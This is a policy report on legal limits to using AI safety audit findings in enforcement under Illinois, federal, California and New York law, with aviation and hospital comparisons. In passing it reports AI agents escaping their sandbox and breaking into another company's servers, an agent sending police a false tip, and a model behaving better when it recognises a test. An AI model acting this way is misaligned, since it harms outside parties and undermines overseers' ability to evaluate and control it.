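# Legal limits on using safety audit findings in enforcement against AI developers

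## What safety auditors see and who might use it

In a safety audit, a private auditor or a public body examines an AI developer's models, records or practices to judge whether the models are safe or whether the company complies with safety rules. An audit that a government carries out or compels is an inspection. Auditors need to see things that a developer shows to almost nobody else, and some of what they learn could support a fine, a lawsuit or a prosecution. Anything an auditor learns is a finding, whether it is a line in the final report or a log entry noticed in passing. Enforcement is action to punish or compel, such as a fine, an injunction, an order to stop or criminal charges.

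It is an open question whether the law can limit auditors to looking for safety problems and bar anyone from using their findings to punish the company. Supporters of this separation expect developers to be more candid with an auditor who cannot get them fined. Opponents see no reason why a company should escape a penalty just because an auditor found the violation. A third group would permit some uses of the findings and forbid others.

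### What an audit examines

Audits usually start from a safety framework, the protocol that large developers publish for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk (US statutes call it a frontier AI framework). The promises in it have legal force in some places. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). An auditor therefore compares the promises with what the developer did, which requires some mix of model weights, logs, test results and interviews.

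Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model behaves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network. Nobody can learn much by reading them, but anyone with a copy can run the model and test it for anything. An auditor measuring whether a model helps people make a pathogen could also find out whether it recites private letters or copyrighted novels from its training data. Even without the weights, an evaluator may get unusually deep access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists what the European Union's code of practice contemplates where security allows: the values a network computes as it works, the raw scores it gives to each candidate for the next word, the text in which it reasons before answering, and "helpful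 only" versions with minimal guardrails. A helpful-only version shows what the model can do for a user who gets past the safeguards, and a written record of that would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

Logs are stored records of what a model, its users or the developer's staff did. Auditors need them when a model works as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps without a human prompting each one. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight will pass a run in which it made a huge mistake on the way, so the auditor has to read every step. Those steps also show whatever the agent interacted with. The same article mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about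 an unsolved homicide, and the log of a run like that would interest a detective as well as an auditor. Logs also contain the conversations of users who were not writing with an auditor in mind.

Test results can be more sensitive than the summaries developers already publish, because the auditor sees the full set with dates. The dates show whether a test was run before or after release, and how many attempts came before a pass. A missing result also counts as a finding.

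A developer has the least control over interviews. If an auditor asks an engineer how release reviews work, the engineer may say that the last one was skipped because the launch date was too close. Restrictions on the auditor's notes also don't apply to the engineer. METR explains that in California and Illinois, staff responsible for assessing or managing risk have a protected right to take evidence of a violation to the state attorney general.

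METR reads the audits that Illinois will require as procedural, meaning that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. For a company worried about stray findings, this may be worse than a test of the model alone. A procedural audit consists largely of reading records and questioning staff, which can reveal a skipped meeting or a dishonest email that a model test would rarely turn up.

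### Who does the auditing in late 2026

Some auditors are private firms that the law requires developers to hire. In the United States, such requirements are mostly still to come. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an annual independent audit, but only from 1 January 2028. California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, as CSIS notes. Legislators in both states had included a requirement to use them in their bills but later removed it.

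Several proposals would go further. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the very largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the federal government to assess them. The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By November, one of its two lead authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was reworking it and might proceed without her Republican partner, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). In California, State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill that would provide for independent verification and require developers to commit a share of their research to safety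 (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

Until one of these takes effect, private evaluators in the United States work largely by invitation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that argues for licensing evaluators, describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as living on "whatever access they can negotiate". The Associated Press similarly reports that the big laboratories can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

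Government institutes that test models by agreement with developers are a different kind of auditor. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its recent work includes a chemistry benchmark built with a contractor, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. According to CSIS, it has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to test their models before release. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*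 reports that the White House did not release the text, so outsiders cannot check whether the framework limits what the government may do with the results.

The Associated Press reported that CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head and no recent publications on model safety. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has roughly eight times the budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They are the only sources for that claim. If it is right, results that developers handed over for technical testing may now reach political staff through a channel that leaves few written records.

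Some regulators can demand material and penalise a refusal. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI, and CNA reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of mid-October. But US enforcers with broader remits can act. State attorneys general can sue under the new state laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, can subpoena documents in any investigation it opens. The federal government has also used export controls. In June it issued a directive that, according to CSIS, cut off everyone but US citizens from two Anthropic models.

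A developer's ability to refuse an audit or negotiate its terms depends on how the auditor gained access. The developer can turn down an institute, though it loses some goodwill by doing so, or bargain over how the institute may use the results. It has no such leverage with a regulator. An auditing firm that the developer must hire by statute falls between the two, because the developer chooses and pays the firm but the state requires the audit.

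### From a finding to a case

The simplest way for audit findings to reach an enforcer is through the report itself, which doesn't require the auditor to accuse anyone. Illinois developers will have to send the attorney general a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and the federal bill would let the US Attorney General see a verification organization's unredacted report on request.

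An auditor may also refer a violation directly to an enforcer. Under the US House of Representatives bill, a verification organization may refer breaches of the bill's verification rules to the Attorney General. It must also alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft contains a similar 72-hour duty, according to CNA.

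Where neither happens, a subpoena or a discovery request can compel production. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify, and discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant material. Both can work years after the audit because the audit laws make companies keep the evidence. An Illinois developer, for example, must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Illinois gives private citizens no right to sue under its Act, but a plaintiff suing under another law can still ask for the report. Congress may ask for it too. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Senator Ed Markey wrote that they would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to pursue. A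 congressional committee cannot fine anyone, but it can publish what it obtains, where enforcers can read it.

Finally, a finding can serve as a lead. The enforcer uses the protected information to work out where to look but never presents it, which lawyers call derivative use. An official who hears that an agent broke into a certain company can ask that company for its own server records. The eventual case file will contain nothing from the audit, so derivative use is much harder to detect than a report attached to a complaint. Leads can also cross borders. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European regulators to share information with their American counterparts.

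### Protections that people confuse

Developers and legislators often talk about "protecting" audit findings. The word covers at least four different rules, three of which do not restrict an enforcer who already has the information.

Illinois will let developers require their auditors to keep information confidential and forbid them to copy or remove documents. These terms keep findings from competitors and the press, but they do not apply to an attorney general whom the statute entitles to the report. A private confidentiality agreement is also generally not a defence to a subpoena.

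An exemption from public-records law is narrower still. Freedom-of-information statutes let anyone request documents that the government holds, unless those documents are exempt. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports. It also exempted auditors' work papers and notes "to the extent such materials come into the possession of" the state's emergency management agency or the attorney general, evidently expecting that they sometimes would. Journalists cannot get the exempt documents from the state, but the attorney general's lawyers can still read them and use them to build a case.

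Immunity protects a person from liability, whatever the evidence shows. The federal bill would give it to licensed verification organizations. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue these organizations only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This immunity would not protect the model's developer.

A use bar is a legal rule that forbids using certain information in enforcement. The company remains liable, so an enforcer who can prove the same violation from other evidence may still proceed, unless the bar extends to derivative use. A purpose limit allows information to be used only for the purpose for which it was obtained, so it can act as a use bar if enforcement falls outside that purpose. The Illinois Act contains confidentiality provisions and a records exemption but no use bar.

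### Three findings in one set of logs

Suppose that an auditor is reading a developer's logs to check whether the company complied with its safety framework, and comes across three things:

1. The framework promised a particular safety test before release, and nobody ran it.
2. One of the developer's AI agents entered another company's computers.
3. Messages between executives suggest that they misled investors.

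The auditor was there to look for lapses like the skipped test. In Illinois the report must describe material deviations from the Act's requirements, so this finding would normally reach the attorney general, along with the auditor's explanation of why the test was skipped. The developer could face the penalty for breaking its framework, which is up to $1 million for a first violation.

The intrusion concerns safety, but it lies outside the question the auditor was answering. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks. The institute is an auditor, so a tester's logs, as well as a developer's, could contain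 evidence of a break-in. Such an intrusion may raise questions under computer-crime law and may give the victim a claim for damages, yet the state might learn of it only through the audit. The Illinois Act makes loss of control a reportable incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore probably have no duty to report an agent that only copied files from a stranger's server, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to catastrophic risk. The federal bill has no injury requirement.

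The investor messages are a matter for securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutors and shareholders can all invoke, and have no bearing on whether the company complied with its framework. They matter more now that AI developers are turning to the public markets. Anthropic filed in October for what KALW expected to be the largest stock market debut ever. The Illinois list of report contents does not call for such messages, so they would most likely stay in the auditor's notes, if the developer had allowed notes, until a subpoena arrived or the auditor mentioned them to an official. The Act does not require the auditor to pass them on or bar anyone from using them.

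## The case for using findings in enforcement

From 2028, a developer that skips a safety test it promised to run will have broken Illinois law, and an auditor will be in a position to notice. People who want enforcers to use audit findings start from cases like this. They argue that when the state has made a company open its records and the records show a violation, it is hard to justify requiring the attorney general to ignore it.

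The simplest argument for using audit findings in enforcement is that an audit without consequences is only advice. Suppose an auditor reports that a company keeps releasing models before it finishes testing whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. Finishing the tests would delay each release by several weeks, and if nobody can act on the report, the company faces no penalty for ignoring it. A competitor that did wait is then at a disadvantage and has a reason not to wait next time. A fine fixes this only if it exceeds what the company saves by releasing early.

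The sponsors of the federal audit bill hold a version of this view. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the discussion draft that she and Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. The draft would require outside audits of large developers, and courts could fine developers that broke the rules or order them to comply. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive all the non-public information from the audits, and could sue on it alongside the federal Attorney General. Her office argues that with several enforcers, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". This is in effect an argument for sharing findings with more people who can sue, which is close to the opposite of a use bar. The office does not discuss use bars, though, so we can only infer how it would answer a developer who asked for one.

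A use bar could also help companies shelter violations. Suppose a developer's lawyers find emails showing that staff misreported test results. The bar gives them a reason to show the emails to the auditor, because the company can then argue that any case built on them came from protected information. This objection is fairly weak if the bar covers only the auditor's report, since a prosecutor can still subpoena the emails, which existed before the audit. It is serious if the bar extends to derivative use, because the prosecutor may have to show that the investigation would have found the emails anyway, which is difficult years after the event.

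The argument is strongest when a finding concerns a danger that still exists. Suppose an auditor discovers that contractors can copy the weights of a model that gives real help with weapons, and the report reaches a state office. Because enforcement includes injunctions and orders to stop, a complete bar on using findings would prevent the office from ordering the company to secure the weights. If thieves then take the model, the company will have saved some money on security, other people will bear the harm, and the public will learn that officials had known for months. Most people who favour a bar would presumably make an exception for imminent danger. The remaining disagreement would be about past violations, where a fine mainly serves to deter future ones.

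Supporters of enforcement also argue that companies' incentive to hide things from an auditor who can get them fined matters less when the auditor has a statutory right of access. Airlines and victims of hacking get some legal protection for what they report because regulators depend on them to come forward. An auditor with a right of access depends much less on voluntary disclosure. The argument is stronger for documents than for interviews, because a statute can't make engineers volunteer information.

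*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, named third-party auditing among the ideas that already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates. But a company can welcome audits and still object to the state using the results in enforcement.

### How an Illinois audit leads to a penalty

The Illinois Act's audit requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

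The process starts with a safety framework, which a large developer must write, publish, put into practice and comply with. The Illinois General Assembly listed ten subjects the framework must address, including the protection of unreleased weights, the risks of models the developer uses internally, and the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, though it did not specify those thresholds.

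Each year the developer hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The audit covers the whole section containing the framework duty, including its requirement to report on each new model and its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

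The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain each material deviation, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. An enforcer would especially value the explanations, because the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Forgetting a test looks less serious than dropping it to meet a launch date. But the auditor, whom the developer chose, decides which deviations are material.

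The developer must also publish on its website, with a summary, the redacted report that the attorney general receives within 30 days. Publication makes it awkward to design a bar on using the report in enforcement, because it would be odd to forbid the attorney general to rely on a document that any journalist, competitor or foreign regulator can download.

Only the attorney general can then sue for the civil penalty. Violations that carry a penalty include failing to commission the audit, failing to send a compliant report, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its framework, so the state would know from the start what to look for, though it would still have to prove its case in court.

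The Act has no provision barring the use of audit findings in enforcement. The closest provision restricts a different document, the periodic summary of risks from internal use of models, to officials with a specific need to know, which a lawyer preparing a case would presumably have. Another clause strongly supports using the findings, since under it the Act's duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". If the attorney general finds evidence of consumer fraud in an audit report, nothing in the Act prevents a fraud suit.

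The penalties may be too small to make audit findings more than advice. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is much less. If delaying a major release by a month costs tens of millions of dollars, a company that considers only money will pay the fine rather than delay, though bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

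The Act also penalises companies for breaking commitments they write themselves, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. An auditor can check a commitment to run a named test before every release much more easily than a commitment to "appropriate evaluation". The main safeguard is that a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

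### What the developer can black out

In practice, redaction limits enforcement more than any legal protection does. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The attorney general may ask for access to the report, but is entitled only to the report "with redactions", and so receives the same redacted document.

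The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected secret, and must keep the removed text for five years. A developer that redacts more than necessary has arguably failed to send a compliant report, which is itself a violation. But the Act names nobody to review redactions, and the attorney general would have to suspect over-redaction without seeing the text, perhaps after a tip from a whistleblower.

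The attorney general may still be able to subpoena the unredacted report in an investigation under another law. The Act exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the attorney general to obtain some, although they did not give the attorney general a right to them.

Redaction probably affects the most dangerous findings most. The permitted grounds for redaction easily cover how a model got around its safeguards or which servers hold the weights, but not the fact that nobody held a required review meeting. An attorney general who works only from the redacted reports may therefore see the full details of procedural lapses but only an outline of the technical hazards.

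### The three findings under the Illinois Act

Take again the auditor who finds a skipped test, an agent that broke into another company's computers, and messages suggesting that executives misled investors.

The developer would struggle to redact all mention of the skipped test, since the fact that a test never happened is unlikely to be a trade secret. The developer might redact what the test was meant to measure if disclosing that would help someone build a weapon, but the attorney general would still read that the company had omitted "an evaluation", which would be enough for a penalty.

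The developer may have committed a further violation. When it released the model, it had to publish a summary of the risk assessments carried out under its framework. If the summary implied that the test had taken place, it was a false statement, which the Act penalises separately unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. The Act does not specify whether two violations found in one audit count as a first and a subsequent one, so the maximum penalty could be $2 million or $4 million, depending on how a court reads it.

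Whether the intrusion appears in the report depends on what the developer promised in its framework, which has to cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight. If the developer promised that agents would run only in a closed environment with a person monitoring them, and nobody was monitoring this one, the auditor would describe the intrusion as part of that failure. If the framework contained only general language, the auditor might have no deviation to report. The developer would also have good grounds to redact the report heavily, since an account of the escape would expose weaknesses in its security. The attorney general might learn that an agent had escaped but not whose computers it had entered, and the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

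Whether the investor messages fall within the audit depends on what the executives lied about. If they exaggerated revenue, the messages are outside its scope. But if they told investors that the company had followed its safety framework when they knew it had not, they may have broken the Act, because its ban on false statements about compliance is not limited to official filings. That ban is in the section the auditor examines, so a conscientious auditor would have to report the messages as a material deviation. The attorney general could then seek a penalty and also pass the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Evidence of securities fraud could therefore reach an enforcer through an ordinary safety audit, without the auditor going beyond the audit's scope.

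### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would create two audits. The first is a yearly compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois text. The second, for the very largest companies, is continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organization. The US House of Representatives bill treats their results differently:

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal verification |
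|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| What the attorney general can obtain under the law itself | Redacted report | Redacted report | Unredacted report and supporting materials, on request |
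| Check on redactions | No reviewer named | Commerce Department receives an unredacted copy | Commerce Department reviews them if an attorney general objects |
| Clause barring use in enforcement | None | None | None |

The verification organization would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Either of them would have to give the US Attorney General the full report and the material behind it, which would remove much of the difficulty that redaction creates in Illinois. The bill's public-records exemption, like the one in Illinois, does not restrict prosecutors.

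Verification organizations would also have their own reason to record problems. The Commerce Department could revoke an organization's license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe. The organization could defend itself by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to apply. An organization that softened its report to please a client would lose that defence.

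The bill's section on verification penalizes a developer for breaching certain duties, but not for an assessment that finds its safeguards inadequate. The duties are to hire a verification organization, give it access, respond to its reports, obtain extra assessments when the government orders them, and publish redacted versions. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation per day.

After an adverse report, the developer has 14 days to describe the corrections it has made or intends to make. The organization then has a week to give an opinion on whether they are adequate, and the developer must send the Commerce Department an account that includes this opinion. A material misrepresentation in that account is a violation. But a developer could file everything on time, admit that it would not make the recommended correction, and break none of the listed duties. To that extent, the bill's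 verification scheme can be criticized for making audits merely advisory.

The gap has a plausible explanation. The organization judges whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable experts will disagree about that. Fining a company $1 million a day because a private firm weighed the benefits and risk differently would be hard to defend in court, whereas a missed deadline is easy to prove.

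An adverse finding can still lead to enforcement by other routes. One is the federal bill's separate requirement that a large developer comply with its own framework, which also carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. If a court decided that skipping a required test was a violation that continued until the test was run, a company that ran it 60 days late could owe $60 million. Illinois does not multiply the penalty by the number of days for the same failure. The federal bill also makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by writing a weak framework, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

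The other route is an emergency order. When a verification organization concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Disobeying either order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

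The developer could challenge a provisional order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to disclose all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. In many cases that evidence would be the auditor's finding. A use bar that covered orders to stop would therefore remove the best evidence for using the bill's strongest power. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this section of the bill would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would make the loss harder to make up.

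State attorneys general could opt in to the reports and referrals and bring their own cases. But once the US Attorney General sued a developer over a violation, no state could start a suit against that developer over it, and any state suit already under way would pause. A federal Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case to block or delay stronger state suits. That somewhat weakens the sponsors' promise of several independent enforcers.

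### Where the federal bill stands

The 269-page June draft came out soon after Illinois legislators passed their bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The drafters then split it so that different committees could take different parts. The safety provisions became a stand-alone bill, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte sponsored it as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

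The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the text had still not appeared ten days later. A bill that has not passed lapses when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

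The main known change in the updated version is a switch to "floor preemption" (the term in its summary), under which state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal law does. The July version would have stopped states from imposing or enforcing new obligations on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as that version's targets. Illinois would have lost its own audit, and its attorney general would have had to opt in to the federal system instead.

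Somebody would then have to decide which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. A state use bar would be hard to classify. Its supporters would argue that candid audits protect the public better than fines do, while its opponents would argue that a law that stops an attorney general from suing protects the company. If the opponents won, states might be unable to try a use bar at all.

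*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December, where Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should find the strongest protections the states have enacted and match them. He was speaking about state AI laws in general, not about audit findings. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, wanted one consistent national standard, which could include or omit a bar on using audit findings in enforcement. Neither position settles whether such a bar should exist.

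### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allow enforcement against developers but require no outside audit, so the states' attorneys general have fewer findings to work from. If a California developer invites in an evaluator who discovers that the developer ignored its own framework, the state can seek a penalty. The practical obstacle in both states is that the attorney general may never learn of such a finding, because neither law provides for an audit report. The attorney general would have to learn of it some other way, such as from a published evaluation, an employee or a subpoena.

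The 2025 draft of SB 813, also in California, would have protected a developer from certain civil suits if a private body approved by the state had certified its model. A rule like this, which shields companies that meet set conditions, is called a safe harbour. The draft would have gone further than a use bar, because an injured person could have lost even with strong evidence from an independent source. Opponents of safe harbours object that they let a company use its certificate as a defence against the people certification was meant to protect. The objection is stronger when the company chooses and pays the certifier. By the time the bill became law, legislators had dropped the immunity and the scheme was voluntary, so a developer that fears what a verifier might find can decline to take part.

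California's AB 1405 deals more with auditors than with developers. As it stood in 2025, the bill would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. These measures might make findings more reliable, and so more useful to a prosecutor, but they would not settle who may use them.

The White House accord of September 2026 carries the least legal weight. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it cannot require a company to send its auditor's findings to the government or excuse the company from a subpoena for them. It could still create liability indirectly. If a signatory assures investors that an outside auditor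 checks its safety work, but its executives ignore the auditor's findings, the Securities and Exchange Commission may have grounds to ask whether the assurance was misleading.

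## The case for barring findings from enforcement

A right of access lets an auditor see the records a developer has, but staff decide from day to day what goes into them. Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. She can write this in the test log, where an auditor will read it, or just mention it to a colleague. If the log could become evidence against the company, its lawyers will prefer that she not write it down. They may also tell staff to raise such worries only with them, so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential talks with lawyers out of evidence, covers the conversation. The auditor then receives all the developer's records without learning of the problem, even though nobody has destroyed or withheld anything.

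The main argument for a use bar is that auditors depend on what people choose to write down and say, and people choose differently when they expect punishment. This affects interviews most, because an engineer can answer every question truthfully and still leave out something the auditor didn't know to ask about.

Fear of penalties can also distort an Illinois developer's choice of auditor. A firm known for blunt reports will lead to fines for its clients, so developers have a reason to hire a gentler one. Barring fines based on audit reports would weaken that reason. It would also weaken the incentive to write vague safety frameworks, since an auditor's finding that a developer broke a promise would no longer lead straight to a penalty.

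Candour is more valuable when hazards are poorly understood. A boiler inspector mostly checks for dangers that engineers catalogued long ago, so the state loses little if the factory owner says little. AI developers are still discovering dangers by encountering them, as they did with the containment failures of summer 2026. A frank account of how one agent got out could help every other developer close the same gap, and may well be worth more than the $1 million that Illinois could collect for a first violation.

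The case for a bar depends on how many more hazards staff disclose and whether the company fixes them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose staff know of 20 serious hazards. If findings can lead to fines, staff tell the auditor about 5, and the threat of a fine makes the company careful enough to avoid 3 more. Under a bar, staff disclose 12, but the company is less careful and the 3 extra hazards appear. That is 7 more hazards disclosed and 3 new ones created, which improves safety if the company fixes what the auditor reports. The bar makes safety worse if staff disclose only 6, or if the company ignores the report, as it may when it faces no penalty.

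### Who wants a bar for AI

Nobody appears to have argued publicly for a complete bar on using AI audit findings in enforcement. The closest text is a clause in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. Under the clause, if a company gave information to the federal AI testing center, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such entity with respect to which such information relates".

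The clause fits badly with the rest of the draft. It applies to information that the center receives in carrying out its listed duties. One of those duties is running the audit system, which includes "referring matters arising from such audits and assessments to the Attorney General" for enforcement. The clause also protects only the entity that supplied the information. An audit report comes from the auditor, so a prosecutor could argue that the clause does not protect the developer. It does seem to cover the developer's own follow-up report, which summarises the auditor's main findings. A court would probably reconcile these provisions by confining the bar to information that companies volunteer, since otherwise the center could refer very little. The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions contain no such bar.

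The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, takes the incident-sharing approach. Companies and researchers could voluntarily report AI safety and security incidents to a federal database. The government would have to keep the reports from the public, and companies would not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sending them. The bill would also separately block lawsuits against companies for sharing information about foreign threats. None of these provisions would stop an enforcer from using the information in a report. The bill also does not restrict how the government may use the model weights that developers would have to make available to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before releasing a frontier model.

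Business groups have come closest to making the candour argument, though about hacking threats rather than audits. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July letter in which several industry associations argued that Gold Eagle depends on the legal protections in a 2015 cybersecurity law. Gold Eagle is a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities in the age of AI. The Cato Institute describes the June draft's required disclosures as a "paper trail" that regulators can consult when deciding whether to take enforcement action. It doesn't object, though as a libertarian think tank it might be expected to want similar protection for audits.

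In 2024 a group of researchers that included Shayne Longpre and Sayash Kapoor proposed a different kind of protection, a safe harbour for outsiders who test AI models in good faith, so that developers would not sue them or close their accounts. A researcher could reasonably want this protection from developers while opposing a use bar, which protects developers from the state.

### How existing US bars work

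Supporters of a bar can point to several American laws that restrict how enforcers or courts may use safety information. The best-known system protects pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's licence, so NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses in its place since 1976. The FAA may not seek information that would identify the people involved, and NASA may not release it. According to an FAA circular, NASA removes identifying details and publishes periodic findings.

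Under *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, the FAA will not use reports submitted to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program "(or information derived therefrom) in any enforcement action", except for information about accidents and criminal offences. The words in brackets extend the bar to derivative use. Under the FAA's *Business Rules* for the database, reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

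Beyond the use bar, a pilot who files within 10 days can also avoid a penalty. Air Facts Journal points out that the FAA often learns of the same event from another source and investigates. The FAA can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot meets some other conditions.

Airlines' flight-data programmes are more like an audit of logs. An airline collects data from its aircraft to spot problems such as landing approaches that crews flew too fast. Under 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Flight recorders capture data automatically, but the programmes are voluntary, and an airline that feared enforcement could decide never to look at the data. AI developers similarly choose how much of their agents'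 activity to log and review.

The law on accident reports is narrower. The NTSB investigates crashes but has no power to fine an airline for them. 49 USC 1154(b) bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. A victim's lawyer therefore can't read the NTSB's conclusion about the cause to a jury. The lawyer can still use the facts, because NTSB regulations treat investigators' factual reports separately. The statute doesn't mention fines or prosecutions.

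Hospitals have much wider protection. They can send their analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organization, a body that the federal health department lists for the purpose. Under 42 USC 299b-22 this "patient safety work product" is privileged, so federal, state and local courts and agencies generally can't subpoena it or admit it as evidence. In a criminal case, a judge may review the work product privately and allow its disclosure if it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The patient's medical record stays outside the privilege even if the hospital sends a copy to the organization. The hospital must still make any reports that other laws require.

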